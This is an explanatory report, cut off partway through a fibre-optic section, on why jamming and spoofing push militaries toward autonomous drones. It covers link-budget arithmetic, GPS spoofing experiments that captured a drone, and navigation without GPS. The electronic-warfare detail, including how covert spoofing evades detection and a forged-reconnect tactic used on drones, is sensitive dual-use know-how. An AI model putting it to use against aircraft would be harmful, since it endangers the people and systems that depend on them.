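# Lost communications and the case for self-reliant military autonomy

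## What are contested, degraded and denied communications, and why do armed forces expect them?

Armed forces steer most of their unmanned vehicles by radio and guide many of their weapons by satellite navigation, and a capable enemy can block or falsify both kinds of signal. This weakness has become a standard argument for military autonomy, meaning machines that can carry on when no person can reach them. The argument rests on two claims, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other. The first is that losing the link creates a need for autonomy, because a machine that receives no orders still has to do something, even if it only flies home. The second is that autonomy without a link creates a need for self-assessment, because with nobody watching, the machine has to track whether it can still do its task and fall back on something safer if it can't.

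The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed propeller aircraft that has flown in combat since 2007, depends on two radio services. One is the datalink, which carries the crew's commands to the aircraft and returns its video and status. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), a team at a forward airfield handles take-off and landing over a direct, line-of-sight link, and a crew in the continental United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The satellite is necessary because the Reaper has a range of 1,150 miles, and the curve of the Earth cuts off a direct link at roughly 300 miles, even when the aircraft is at its ceiling of 50,000 feet. A command and the picture that shows its result spend about half a second in transit through a satellite in geostationary orbit. This delay matters far more on landing than in cruise, where it has little effect.

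The other service is GPS. Satellites broadcast timed signals, and a receiver on the aircraft calculates its position and the exact time from them. The autopilot needs that position to hold a route, the crew needs it to find the map coordinates of a spot in the video, and some of the bombs the aircraft can carry also steer by GPS.

Without the datalink, the pilot can neither see nor steer, but the aircraft still knows its position and can follow a route stored on board. Without GPS, the pilot keeps control, but the position estimate drifts because the aircraft must rely on motion sensors, whose errors accumulate by the minute. An aircraft that loses both receives no instructions and has a steadily worse estimate of where it is. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said that enemy fire did not account for every Reaper lost in that year's war with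 Iran, and that some crashed after communication with their operators failed. The official gave no number, so the remark shows that such losses happen but gives little indication of how often.

### The vocabulary

A contested link is one that an enemy is attacking. A degraded link works only partly or at times, and a denied link doesn't work at all. "Degraded" and "denied" describe how well a link works, whatever the cause. A well-protected link may work perfectly even under attack, and a mountain can block a link even when no enemy is nearby.

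Official usage is less precise. US Air Force doctrine, such as *AFDP 3-0, Operations*, uses the term "contested, degraded, or operationally limited environments", often shortened to CDO. Tompkins (2018), an Air Force intelligence officer, searched joint and Air Force doctrine for a way to categorise such an environment and found none. The closest was a tactics manual's definition of contested operations as "operations limited by adversary capability and/or actions". Tompkins then built a scale specifically for communications between an air headquarters and the intelligence staff of a flying wing. At the low level, at least one means of communication survives. The higher levels depend on how long all of them have been down, because the commander's last guidance is out of date after 72 hours. A scale for a drone would have to use seconds and minutes, but the severity of an outage would still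 depend on how quickly the last instructions go out of date.

In its electromagnetic spectrum strategy, the Department of Defense (2020) classifies spectrum problems by cause. Spectrum is contested when an enemy disrupts or deceives friendly systems, congested when too many military and civilian users accidentally interfere with each other, and constrained when regulation reduces the share the military can use.

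The Army has its own set of terms for space services such as GPS and satellite communications: "denied, degraded and disrupted". The U.S. Army's *FM 3-14* (2019), the field manual on space operations, defines denying a service as eliminating it totally but temporarily, disrupting it as impairing it temporarily, and degrading it as impairing it permanently, usually through physical damage. A GPS signal that becomes unreliable for ten minutes near a jammer is therefore disrupted in the manual's terms, though in ordinary English it would be called degraded. Another variant, DDIL, stands for "denied, degraded, intermittent or limited", according to ExecutiveBiz's *DDIL*. Separating intermittent links from denied ones is useful because a machine that hears from its operator for one minute in ten can hold its requests until that minute, which is impossible under total denial.

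All these definitions concern whether a signal gets through. The Royal Australian Air Force's *In a contested environment* also includes enemy attempts to alter "our confidence in those capabilities". That covers a receiver that appears to work normally but gives the wrong position.

Remote control, automation and autonomy differ in how decisions are made. Under remote control, a person makes them, and control ends when the link is lost. Automation follows a fixed script. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, newer Reapers can take off and land automatically, which frees them from the ground station at the airfield. The software still only carries out steps that engineers set beforehand. An autonomous system chooses among courses of action towards a goal, within limits that people have set. An aircraft that met an unexpected radar and chose between a detour, a lower altitude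 and turning back would be autonomous in this sense. Automation still works without a link, but a script covers only the situations its writers foresaw. A lost link is therefore a reason to have a good script, and a reason for autonomy only if the situation will change in ways the script doesn't cover while the machine is out of contact.

### Anti-access and area denial

That further premise comes from strategic writing about enemies who would try to keep American forces at a distance. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute traces it to wargames that the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, ran in the early and mid-1990s. *Meeting the Anti-Access and Area-Denial Challenge* (Krepinevich, Watts and Work, 2003), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, is an early full statement of it. The study defines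 anti-access (A2) strategies as those that aim to prevent US forces from entering a theatre of operations, and area-denial (AD) operations as those that aim to prevent freedom of action in the narrower area under the enemy's direct control.

They reasoned that future opponents would have noticed how American-led coalitions twice routed the Iraqi army after Iraq let them assemble in the region unopposed. The United States had also brought many of its forces home after the Cold War, and now had to send them abroad through a few large ports and airfields, fixed targets that even a moderate number of missiles could hit. Krepinevich and colleagues considered the reply that the threat was overblown and wouldn't arrive before 2020, but called relying on it a huge gamble.

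Their summary of area-denial methods lists air defences, artillery, missiles, mines, submarines and chemical contamination, but not jamming. It quotes Paul Wolfowitz, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, who proposed unmanned aircraft among the ways to depend less on vulnerable foreign bases. The Reaper fits that proposal, since flying it from the United States keeps most of the crew out of missile range. But flying it from there requires a satellite link, which an enemy can also attack.

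CSBA returned to the subject in 2010 with *AirSea Battle*, which warned that Chinese A2/AD forces could effectively lock the United States out of the Western Pacific. In January 2012, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the terms in an official document, the Joint Operational Access Concept. It defines anti-access as actions and capabilities, usually long-range, meant to keep an opposing force from entering an operational area, and area denial as those, usually shorter-range, meant to limit the force's freedom of action once it is inside. The concept treats the distinction as relative, since a submarine serves anti-access on distant patrol and area denial in coastal waters.

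Jamming became a central concern later. Tompkins observed in 2018 that fighters and surface-to-air missiles are the obvious threats, while planners commonly disregard threats to the distant networks and databases on which command depends. A year later, the Army's field manual described the denied, degraded and disrupted space environment as the result of an enemy's A2/AD strategy. It added that the means of attacking space services are cheap, easy to produce and often hard to locate.

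### A poor guide from Iraq and Afghanistan

The wars in which American drones became well known barely tested their communications. The insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had no air force and no serious radar-guided air defences, and they could not shut down a satellite link across a theatre. The Army's manual says that the United States had faced almost no opposition in space for most of half a century. American habits and equipment developed to suit those conditions. *Denied, Degraded, Disrupted* (Coffey, Rousseau and Mudge, 2018), written from the Army's space command, counted more than 2,500 items of space-enabled equipment in a standard infantry brigade combat team. It compared the danger of losing space support to the roadside bombs of the previous wars, a cheap weapon for which the Army had neither trained nor equipped its soldiers.

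In remarks reported by FlightGlobal, General Mike Hostage, who then led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said that in the Pacific the adversary would "have a vote" on whether an American aircraft could watch the battlefield all year round. In September 2013, when the Air Force was committed to keeping 65 patrols of Predators and Reapers in the air, he called both aircraft "useless" in an anti-access/area-denial (A2/AD) environment because the enemy would promptly shoot them down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *End of 65 Caps* (2013). His objection was that slow aircraft are vulnerable to good missiles. Better autonomy would not have solved that problem, so the Reaper's vulnerability, though people cite it as a case for autonomy, gives it little support.

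Admiral John Richardson, the Navy's top officer, thought the vocabulary encouraged this kind of blurring. On 3 October 2016 he announced that the Navy would stop using A2/AD as a stand-alone term (Doubleday, 2016, *Navy to drop use of 'A2/AD' moniker*). Some people used it to mean an impenetrable zone, others a family of technologies, and others a strategy. In *Deconstructing A2AD*, Richardson gave four reasons for the change. First, enemies have always tried to strike from further away, so the phenomenon isn't new. Second, "denial" is something the enemy hopes to achieve and may not. The red arcs on briefing maps suggest certain defeat, but a successful attack on a ship needs a long chain of steps, and the defender can break any of them. Third, the term focuses attention on operating from outside the arcs when the Navy could fight from within them. Fourth, it distracts from newer problems.

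According to Tangredi in *CNO vs A2AD*, the objection gained no support elsewhere in the Pentagon. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense and a co-author of the 2003 study, liked the term and kept it. Richardson's point about denial still seems right, and it applies to radio as much as to missiles. Jamming has a range and a direction, and countermeasures can weaken it, so "denied" describes a particular link at a particular place and time more accurately than it describes a whole region.

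The Reaper's record in 2025 and 2026 supports this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's profile of the aircraft lists at least seven lost to the Houthis in Yemen in 2025 and about a dozen lost in combat over Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer put the potential cost of recent losses above $1.3 billion, at $30 million to $50 million per aircraft, which implies at least 26 losses. Despite losses that were heavy by either count, the Air Force's chief called the Reaper the war's "most valuable player", in the words of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*. A spokesman for General Atomics, which builds the Reaper and has an interest in selling it, said that the predictions of ineffectiveness "were simply wrong". Commanders kept using the aircraft in large numbers, so it was not useless, and Hostage's forecast was more accurate about the Reaper's losses than about its value.

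### Links that are poor without an enemy

Some machines would operate out of contact even without jamming. According to the Army's manual, tall buildings and mountains can interfere with GPS and block satellite communications. In caves and tunnels, rock blocks both more thoroughly. At long range, a vehicle depends on relays, and each relay adds delay and can fail.

The clearest case is the sea, where salt water absorbs GPS signals and the frequencies that carry drone video within a few centimetres of the surface. Sound travels far under water, but it carries little data and moves at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message to a vehicle 15 kilometres away takes about ten seconds to arrive. A submerged vehicle that needs a position fix or new orders has to come up and expose an antenna, which may reveal its position.

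The US Navy planned around this from the start. Its Unmanned Undersea Vehicle Master Plan of 2004 defined these vehicles as self-propelled submersibles that operate fully autonomously or under minimal supervision, with no tether except perhaps a data cable. It counted vehicles that only follow a pre-programmed mission as fully autonomous, though by the distinction above they are automated. The plan also proposed using undersea vehicles as communication and navigation nodes for other forces, to provide underwater some of the services that satellites provide above the surface.

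Undersea vehicles therefore support the case for self-reliance regardless of any forecast about China. However, they are a limited model for aircraft. The ocean blocks signals constantly and predictably, so designers can plan for silence and schedule contact. An enemy chooses when to block them and can also send false ones.

### What commanders now assume

American officers and analysts increasingly believe that forces should plan for interference with their communications. In 2014, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* said only that a shift towards Asia "may require" unmanned systems to operate in A2/AD areas. In April 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) reported on a conference panel at which Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that forces should take it "as a given" that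 communications would fail in places. Matt Farmer, an Army doctrine analyst, expected communications to be degraded both then and over the next five to seven years.

In a speech on 16 September 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American commanders must now assume that autonomous machines will hunt their troops, that an enemy will track their movements in real time, and that their units will be "jammed across the spectrum" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). He pointed to Ukraine, where some small drones use computer vision to keep heading towards a target after losing GPS or their communications link.

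## How do jamming and spoofing cut off an unmanned vehicle?

An enemy can jam both of the radio services that an unmanned aircraft depends on, the datalink and GPS, by transmitting on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. Spoofing mainly threatens GPS. The spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals, and the receiver calculates a false position from them. The civil GPS signal is unencrypted and carries no proof of its origin, as Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* explains. To forge an operator's commands, an enemy would first have to defeat any encryption on the datalink.

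### Jamming the datalink

Radio waves spread out as they travel, so a receiver twice as far from a transmitter picks up a quarter of the power. The standard expression for this is the Friis law, which *GNSS Accuracy Under White Gaussian Noise Jamming* (2025), a paper from the Netherlands Defence Academy, uses to predict the effect of jammers. Received power equals transmitted power, times the gains of the two antennas, times the square of (wavelength / (4π × distance)). Writing this once for the jammer and once for the operator, then dividing, gives the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone's receiver. If the antenna gains are equal and the two transmissions fill the same band, everything except power and distance cancels:

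J/S = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

If the operator transmits 1 watt and the jammer transmits 10 watts, both from 10 km away, the distances cancel and the jamming reaches the drone ten times stronger than the commands. Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten. A ratio of 10 is 10 dB, 100 is 20 dB and 1,000 is 30 dB.

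The ratio climbs steeply if the drone flies on towards the jammer. With the operator and the jammer 20 km apart and the drone on the straight line between them, the formula gives:

| Distance from operator | Distance from jammer | J/S | J/S in dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 km | 15 km | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 km | 10 km | 10 | 10 |
| 15 km | 5 km | 90 | 19.5 |
| 18 km | 2 km | 810 | 29 |
| 19 km | 1 km | 3,610 | 36 |

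The ratio grows 81-fold between the halfway point and 18 km, because the vehicle gets closer to the jammer and further from the operator. To restore the halfway ratio, the operator would have to transmit 81 watts instead of 1. A jammer beside the target it protects is therefore most effective at the end of the mission, when the operator most wants control.

The link fails when J/S exceeds the receiver's tolerance, which varies widely with the radio's design. The formula also assumes a clear path from both transmitters, so a hill between the jammer and the drone can keep the link working.

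Video travels in the opposite direction, so its receiver is at the operator's station. If the drone also transmits at 1 watt and the same jammer covers the video frequency, the ratio at the station is about 8 when the drone is 18 km out, a hundredth of the ratio at the drone. The operator may therefore still have a usable picture from a drone that has stopped receiving commands.

### Jamming GPS

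GPS is much easier to overpower because its satellites transmit from about 20,000 km up. The system's public specification, *IS-GPS-200N* (2022), sets a minimum ground-level power of -158.5 dBW (decibels relative to one watt), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, for the main civil signal. Park (2025) writes in *Resiliency of GPS/GNSS/PNT System Receivers*, a report for a Pentagon information centre, that GPS signals are about a ten-thousandth as strong as mobile-phone signals.

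By the Friis law, the signal from a 1-watt source 10 km away arrives at about -116 dBW on the GPS frequency. That is 42 dB above the satellite signal, or roughly 16,000 times stronger. The jammer in the datalink example had ten times the power at the same distance but had an advantage of only 10 dB.

A GPS receiver can tolerate a lot of interference because it has the signal's pattern in advance. Each satellite repeats its own published sequence of 1,023 bits every thousandth of a second. The receiver generates the same sequence, shifts it until it lines up with the incoming one, and adds up the matches. The satellite's signal builds up in that sum, while unrelated noise mostly cancels out.

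In GPS World (2003), Börje Forssell and Trond Birger Olsen measured how far this protection goes. They fed three civil receivers a simulated satellite signal and varied the interference in half-decibel steps. The receivers lost three-dimensional navigation when the interference was 36 to 58 dB stronger than the signal, depending on the model and the kind of interference. The 42 dB in the worked example would therefore have defeated only some combinations of receiver and interference. At 1 km, the same source would be 62 dB stronger than GPS, enough to defeat every combination they tested.

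Those receivers are more than twenty years old, but the Dutch simulation gives a similar figure. Its software receiver lost the satellites between about 1 and 1.5 km from a source of only 20 milliwatts, which equals a ratio of 42 to 45 dB. Neither test shows whether a particular military drone would lose GPS. The National Research Council warned in *The Global Positioning System* (1995) that such tolerances are very specific to a mission and its surroundings. According to Park, an antenna that subtracts interference from the horizon can recover about 40 dB.

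A receiver's positions become less accurate well before it loses the satellites. In the Dutch simulation, the error in the measured distance to a GPS satellite had already doubled at 3.5 to 7 km from the source, several times the distance at which the receiver lost its lock. Forssell and Olsen found the largest position errors just before a receiver lost navigation and just after it recovered. One receiver model's errors reached many kilometres while it still marked its position as valid.

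Recovery also took longer than the formula alone would suggest. In one test, a receiver that lost navigation at 36 dB did not regain three-dimensional navigation until the ratio fell to 16 dB. In free space, a 20 dB drop requires being ten times as far from the jammer. A drone leaving a jammed area may therefore remain without GPS long after it passes the point where it lost the signal.

### Spoofing, and why it is harder to notice

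Jamming usually lowers the number of satellites a GPS receiver can track, the strength of each signal relative to the noise, and the receiver's overall quality score. The receiver reports these figures, and Park recommends using them to monitor the health of the signal in real time. When they fall, a flight computer can give GPS less weight. A good spoofer, however, keeps them looking normal. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, note that a simple power meter would detect a spoofer that also jams the real signal, but would typically miss one whose false signals are only slightly stronger than the true ones.

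This makes spoofing harder for a machine to detect than jamming. A jammed machine can register that its position is uncertain, but a spoofed one has a precise position and a receiver that appears to be working normally, so it has no obvious reason to fall back.

Encryption gives military receivers a better defence against spoofing, because the secret code in their signal lets them check that a transmission is authentic. According to Park, the security module that unlocks the older military code adds no resistance to jamming in itself, although the code's faster sequence helps the receiver keep track of the satellites. An enemy who can't forge the signal may still be able to block it, and the aircraft then needs another way to navigate.

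In December 2011, Iran captured an American surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed its datalink and then used false GPS coordinates to make it land there. Shepard and colleagues called the claims "highly questionable" because the aircraft should have been using encrypted signals. They also reported other experts' conjecture that the method might have worked if the drone was programmed to fall back on civil GPS when it lost the military signal. No public evidence shows that it was, but a fallback that relies on an easily faked signal is a real design risk because it gives the enemy a reason to trigger it.

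### The Texas experiments

The same group, from the University of Texas at Austin, tested how hard it would be to capture a drone that relied on civil GPS. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, the group took a Hornet Mini to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Hornet Mini was an $80,000 helicopter of a kind used by police forces, about five feet long and about ten pounds in weight. Its software combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetic compass and small motion sensors.

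The helicopter hovered about 60 feet above a sandy basin while the team transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals first matched the real ones at the helicopter's antenna and then overpowered them, so the receiver switched to them without interruption. The team then introduced a false velocity, and the autopilot flew the other way to correct the apparent drift. When the false signals indicated that the helicopter was rising, the autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot stood by to keep the helicopter from drifting out of control.

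The Hornet Mini descended even though it measured its height only with the altimeter and ignored the GPS height. Its software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, then corrected that prediction with the altimeter, so the false GPS speed still affected the height estimate. The independent altimeter was not enough to protect the aircraft because the software blended the two sources and had no check to reject the one that disagreed.

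Shepard and colleagues concluded that they had achieved short-term control in three dimensions. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) then set out the conditions for capture, which it defines as the point where the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's estimates of its position and velocity. The paper separates overt attacks from covert ones, in which the spoofer also tries to avoid detection by the receiver and by the software that compares GPS with other sensors. In a field test, the researchers captured a helicopter drone and gained rudimentary control of it, but the test ended in a crash.

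The crash fits the judgement of Shepard and colleagues that a spoofer can easily crash a drone but cannot easily control it precisely. Once the false signals have stopped the autopilot from tracking the drone's real position, the spoofer has to steer. That requires knowing continuously where the drone really is, to within metres, and having a model of how its autopilot will react. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, which describes later tests on commercial DJI and Autel drones in a closed chamber, also treats full control without a crash as a problem with many obstacles.

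The accounts differ on how well protected the Hornet Mini was. Shepard and colleagues say it flew in its stock configuration. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes an unprotected aircraft in ideal conditions and reports that, according to the manufacturer, Adaptive Flight, its mode for flying without GPS was off during the test. Both accounts can be true if that mode was optional. The experiments therefore show that a hovering civil drone with no working check on GPS can be captured at short range, but not that an enemy could steer a fast military aircraft with encrypted receivers.

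Spoofing has since spread beyond test ranges. Taylor (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, describes a recent surge in attacks on aircraft. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) records that spoofing interfered with the missions of US border-protection drones near Mexico. Taylor put student pilots in a simulator and falsified the navigation data while leaving the view outside correct. Pilots in that position can compare the map with the ground. An unmanned aircraft can make a similar check only if it has a second source of position and software that compares the two statistically.

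### Drifting on inertial sensors

Most aircraft already have a second source, inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure rotation, and a computer adds these up to estimate how far the aircraft has moved since its last known position. The system neither sends nor receives radio signals, so an enemy can't jam it, but its errors also add up, making the estimate less accurate over time.

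A constant bias in an accelerometer accumulates into a speed error, which in turn accumulates into a position error of ½ × bias × t² after time t. A bias of 1 milli-g (a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 0.0098 metres per second squared) puts the position off by about 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 km after ten minutes.

Gyroscope drift causes a position error that grows even faster, with the cube of time. The drift tilts the computer's estimate of which way is down, so the computer counts a small part of gravity as forward or sideways acceleration. A drift of 10 degrees an hour causes an error of about 17 metres after one minute, similar to the error from the accelerometer bias above, but about 17 km after ten minutes.

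These curves show why the effect of losing GPS depends on the mission. A 1995 National Academies analysis of jammers placed at a target distinguished direct attack from loitering, and observed that a weapon's success after losing GPS depends on the remaining distance and the drift rate. A missile with the 1 milli-g sensor may still hit a large building if it loses GPS one minute away, but a drone that has to search an area for ten minutes will search the wrong place.

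Better instruments slow the growth of position error but can't stop it, as Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*. They used a high-end inertial system whose accelerometers had a bias instability of 7 millionths of a g. By the same formula, a bias of that size would contribute about 12 metres of error in ten minutes. Physicists are developing accelerometers that track clouds of falling atoms, but these would face the same limit. On a long flight, the aircraft therefore needs an occasional position fix from outside.

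### Navigating without GPS

A camera can supply such a fix by matching the ground below to stored satellite images. An older method, terrain matching, uses an altimeter to record the rise and fall of the ground and compares that profile with an elevation map. Cruise missiles have used it for decades. Muradoğlu and colleagues note that camera systems are commercially available but fail in bad weather or poor light, and over featureless areas such as deserts and oceans. Terrain matching works in the dark, but not over flat land or open water, where there is no profile to match.

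An aircraft can use star sights to find its position over the sea. A camera measures the angles of known stars relative to the vertical, and a precise clock accounts for the Earth's rotation. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the vertical moves the calculated position by a nautical mile. Cloud blocks the method altogether, and daylight makes stars much harder to detect. Radar and laser sensors can measure speed over the ground, which slows the drift in the estimated position, but they emit energy that may reveal the aircraft.

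Magnetic navigation avoids most of these problems. Iron-bearing rock in the Earth's crust makes the magnetic field, which has a main strength of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla, vary by roughly 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres. The pattern is stable and geologists have mapped much of it, so an aircraft can compare its readings with the map at night and through cloud without transmitting. But the aircraft's own metal and electronics can produce a disturbance 100 to 1,000 times larger than the variations it needs to measure.

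In February 2025, Muradoğlu and colleagues at Q-CTRL, a Sydney company that develops magnetic navigation equipment, flew a Cessna Caravan more than 6,700 km near Griffith, Australia. Its sensors detected Earth's magnetic field through the field's effect on rubidium atoms. Software estimated the aircraft's own magnetism during the flight and removed it from the readings. After a 365 km flight at 3,600 feet with an airspeed sensor as the only other aid, the inertial system alone was off by 19.3 km and the magnetic system by 515 metres.

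Much of the inertial error probably came from wind, since an airspeed sensor measures motion through the air, not over the ground. When the team gave the system its velocity in three dimensions instead, the inertial error on the same route fell to 319 metres and the magnetic error to 22. That was the trial's best result, but Muradoğlu and colleagues say that real operation without satellites would have only the airspeed sensor, so the 515-metre error is the better guide for a drone without GPS. That accuracy would be enough to bring an aircraft home or point a camera at the right district, but far too coarse to guide a bomb.

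The results were worse at higher altitudes. On flights between 15,000 and 19,000 feet, the magnetic system finished with an error of about 2 km, compared with 40 km for the inertial system. The software can also start from a position that is wrong by up to 4 km. A drone with the 1 milli-g accelerometer would reach that error about 15 minutes after losing GPS. Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ have also flight-tested magnetic navigation on a drone, the Lumberjack, according to *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026).

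Magnetic navigation is less precise where the field hardly varies, and solar storms can shift the field by thousands of nanotesla and hide the pattern. It also needs a good map. Public global maps have a resolution of about 3 km and limited coverage of the oceans, where the variations are often smaller than on land. Muradoğlu and colleagues say their software can detect such conditions and report a larger uncertainty, but they had yet to validate the system over water or during violent manoeuvres. They propose combining it with cameras and star sightings, which tend to fail under different conditions. The Western Pacific, where American planners expect some of the heaviest jamming, is difficult even for this combination, because open water weakens both magnetic and camera matching and cloud can hide the stars.

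## What has jamming done in recent wars, and can better links solve the problem?

The clearest wartime evidence of what jamming does comes from Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell. No operator guides it in flight; it steers by GPS to coordinates the gun crew enters before firing. Early in 2023, Ukrainian crews hit their targets with it more than half the time. Within months the rate fell below 10%, according to TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming*, which summarises a confidential Ukrainian evaluation obtained by The Washington Post. These are field estimates based on direct visual observation, but crews fired nearly 3,000 Excaliburs between December 2022 and August 2023, too many for bad luck to explain the drop.

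Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, described a steeper fall to Congress in March 2024. According to his statement, quoted in Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system is only about 2 weeks* (2024), the success rate started at 70% and fell to 6% after six weeks as Russian forces adapted their jammers. The two accounts give different starting points and speeds for the fall but the same end point. The Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal republished, that Ukraine stopped using some types of Western guided munitions.

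Little except jamming can explain a fall that steep, since air defences rarely intercept artillery shells and a shell has no pilot to make mistakes. But the jamming blocked Excalibur's GPS, and a shell on its way to fixed coordinates has no decisions to make. Its failure is a good reason to fit better antennas and navigation that works without satellites, but it gives almost no support to the case for autonomy.

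### Field estimates and counts

The effect of jamming on other weapons is less clear. Ukraine's armed forces told researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, that nearly 70% of GMLRS rockets, which are guided by GPS and inertial navigation, hit their targets in 2022. The rate fell to around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russian air defences also got much better at shooting the rockets down over those years, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from jamming and how much from interception. There is no hit rate for JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* relies on leaked American documents, which suggest that jamming made some of the bombs miss.

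The most quoted number about drones is RUSI's 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 a month. The same report put at least one major Russian jamming system on every 10 km of front, and Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"* records both figures. UAS Vision noted that the loss estimate came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers and that RUSI did not say which models it covered. Task & Purpose's *Ukraine is losing 10,000 drones per month* attributes the losses to counter-drone weapons as well as jamming, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of jamming. It also can't be converted to a loss rate without the number of flights.

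The Australian Army Research Centre says Ukraine used roughly 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and an average of more than 200,000 a month in 2025. These totals include every attack drone that hit its target, so the 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with losses of 10,000 a month in 2023, unless the two figures cover different kinds of drone.

In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the stretch of front and the operator's skill. A pilot steers these small, cheap drones using video goggles, usually straight into the target. The range is a field estimate and includes failures caused by crashes, bad flying and faulty parts as well as jamming.

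Long-range drones do worse, mostly because of missiles and guns rather than jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025), citing another RUSI study, reports that Ukraine has to send 100 to 150 of them, at up to $80,000 each, for ten to get through Russian air defences. That is a rate of 7 to 10%, similar to the jammed Excalibur's.

Reports from individual jamming units describe how jamming affects drones, but not how often. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit near the Belarusian border that uses a jammer called Oktava to protect the approaches to Kyiv. An officer's maps of flight paths before and after the unit deployed it showed that Russian drones had started to fly around the position, which reduced their range but did not stop them. Some Russian drones turn back towards their last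 good signal when they lose contact, and the unit held these in place by switching the jammer on and off until they ran out of fuel. For a time the unit also sent a forged command to reconnect to the operator, and the drones that obeyed it dropped their real connection, failed to make a new one and fell.

The fighting around Iran has produced even less countable evidence. In June 2025 two oil tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz during heavy GPS interference, but the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. The only evidence from the 2026 war is the unnamed US official's remark about Reapers that crashed after losing contact.

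No public figure therefore shows how many drones jamming alone has brought down. Better evidence that the number is large comes from what both armies have given up to avoid jamming, including payload, range and money.

### Stronger radio links

Engineers can make a radio link much harder to jam while the operator still flies the drone. In the last section's example, the operator's 1-watt transmitter and a 10-watt jammer were 20 km apart. When the drone was 18 km from the operator, the jamming signal reached it 810 times stronger than the commands.

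Frequency hopping reduces this ratio. The operator's radio and the drone's radio switch channels together in an order set by a shared secret key, so a jammer without the key has to spread its power over every channel they might use. With 100 channels, the 10-watt jammer can put only a tenth of a watt into each, and the ratio falls from 810 to about 8. A more sophisticated jammer can detect each hop and follow it, so the radios have to switch again before it can respond.

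A directional antenna helps when the operator's signal and the jammer's signal come from different directions. In the example, the operator is behind the drone and the jammer is ahead of it. An antenna that receives 100 times better from behind than from the front would cut the ratio by another factor of 100. But it adds weight, it has to stay pointed at the operator while the drone banks and turns, and it does little against a second jammer on the operator's side.

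A relay aircraft shortens the distance each transmission has to travel. If a relay with its own 1-watt transmitter hovers 14 km out, the jamming is 54 times stronger than the commands at the relay and 40 times stronger at the drone, compared with 810 times without a relay. That may still be too much without hopping or better antennas. A relay flying high can also relay signals over hills. But this requires an extra aircraft 6 km from the jammer, where the enemy may shoot it down.

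Satellite terminals point upwards, while most jammers are on the ground and off to one side. Ukraine runs tens of thousands of these terminals, and its forces could not keep up their present pace without commercial space services, according to Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French think tank Ifri. They also warn about relying on a single provider. In October 2026, restrictions on American satellite services exposed that reliance, just as some Ukrainian air-defence units reported intercepting around 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). An anti-jam antenna does not help when the supplier restricts the service. Kostiuk and colleagues recommend combining several satellite and ground links, and they say Ukrainian forces already treat degraded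 connections as normal.

The effects of these measures multiply, so a good military datalink can survive jamming many times stronger than what would defeat a hobby radio. But an enemy facing the 100-channel radio can bring a more powerful jammer or move the old one closer. "Any advantage you get is temporary," Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst at RUSI, told Laichter and Moroziuk.

### Fibre-optic cable

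A drone can avoid radio jamming by using a cable. It carries a spool of glass fibre that unwinds behind it as it flies, and commands and video travel along the fibre as light, so there is no radio signal to jam. Hills and walls that would block a radio signal don't interrupt the link either, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact.

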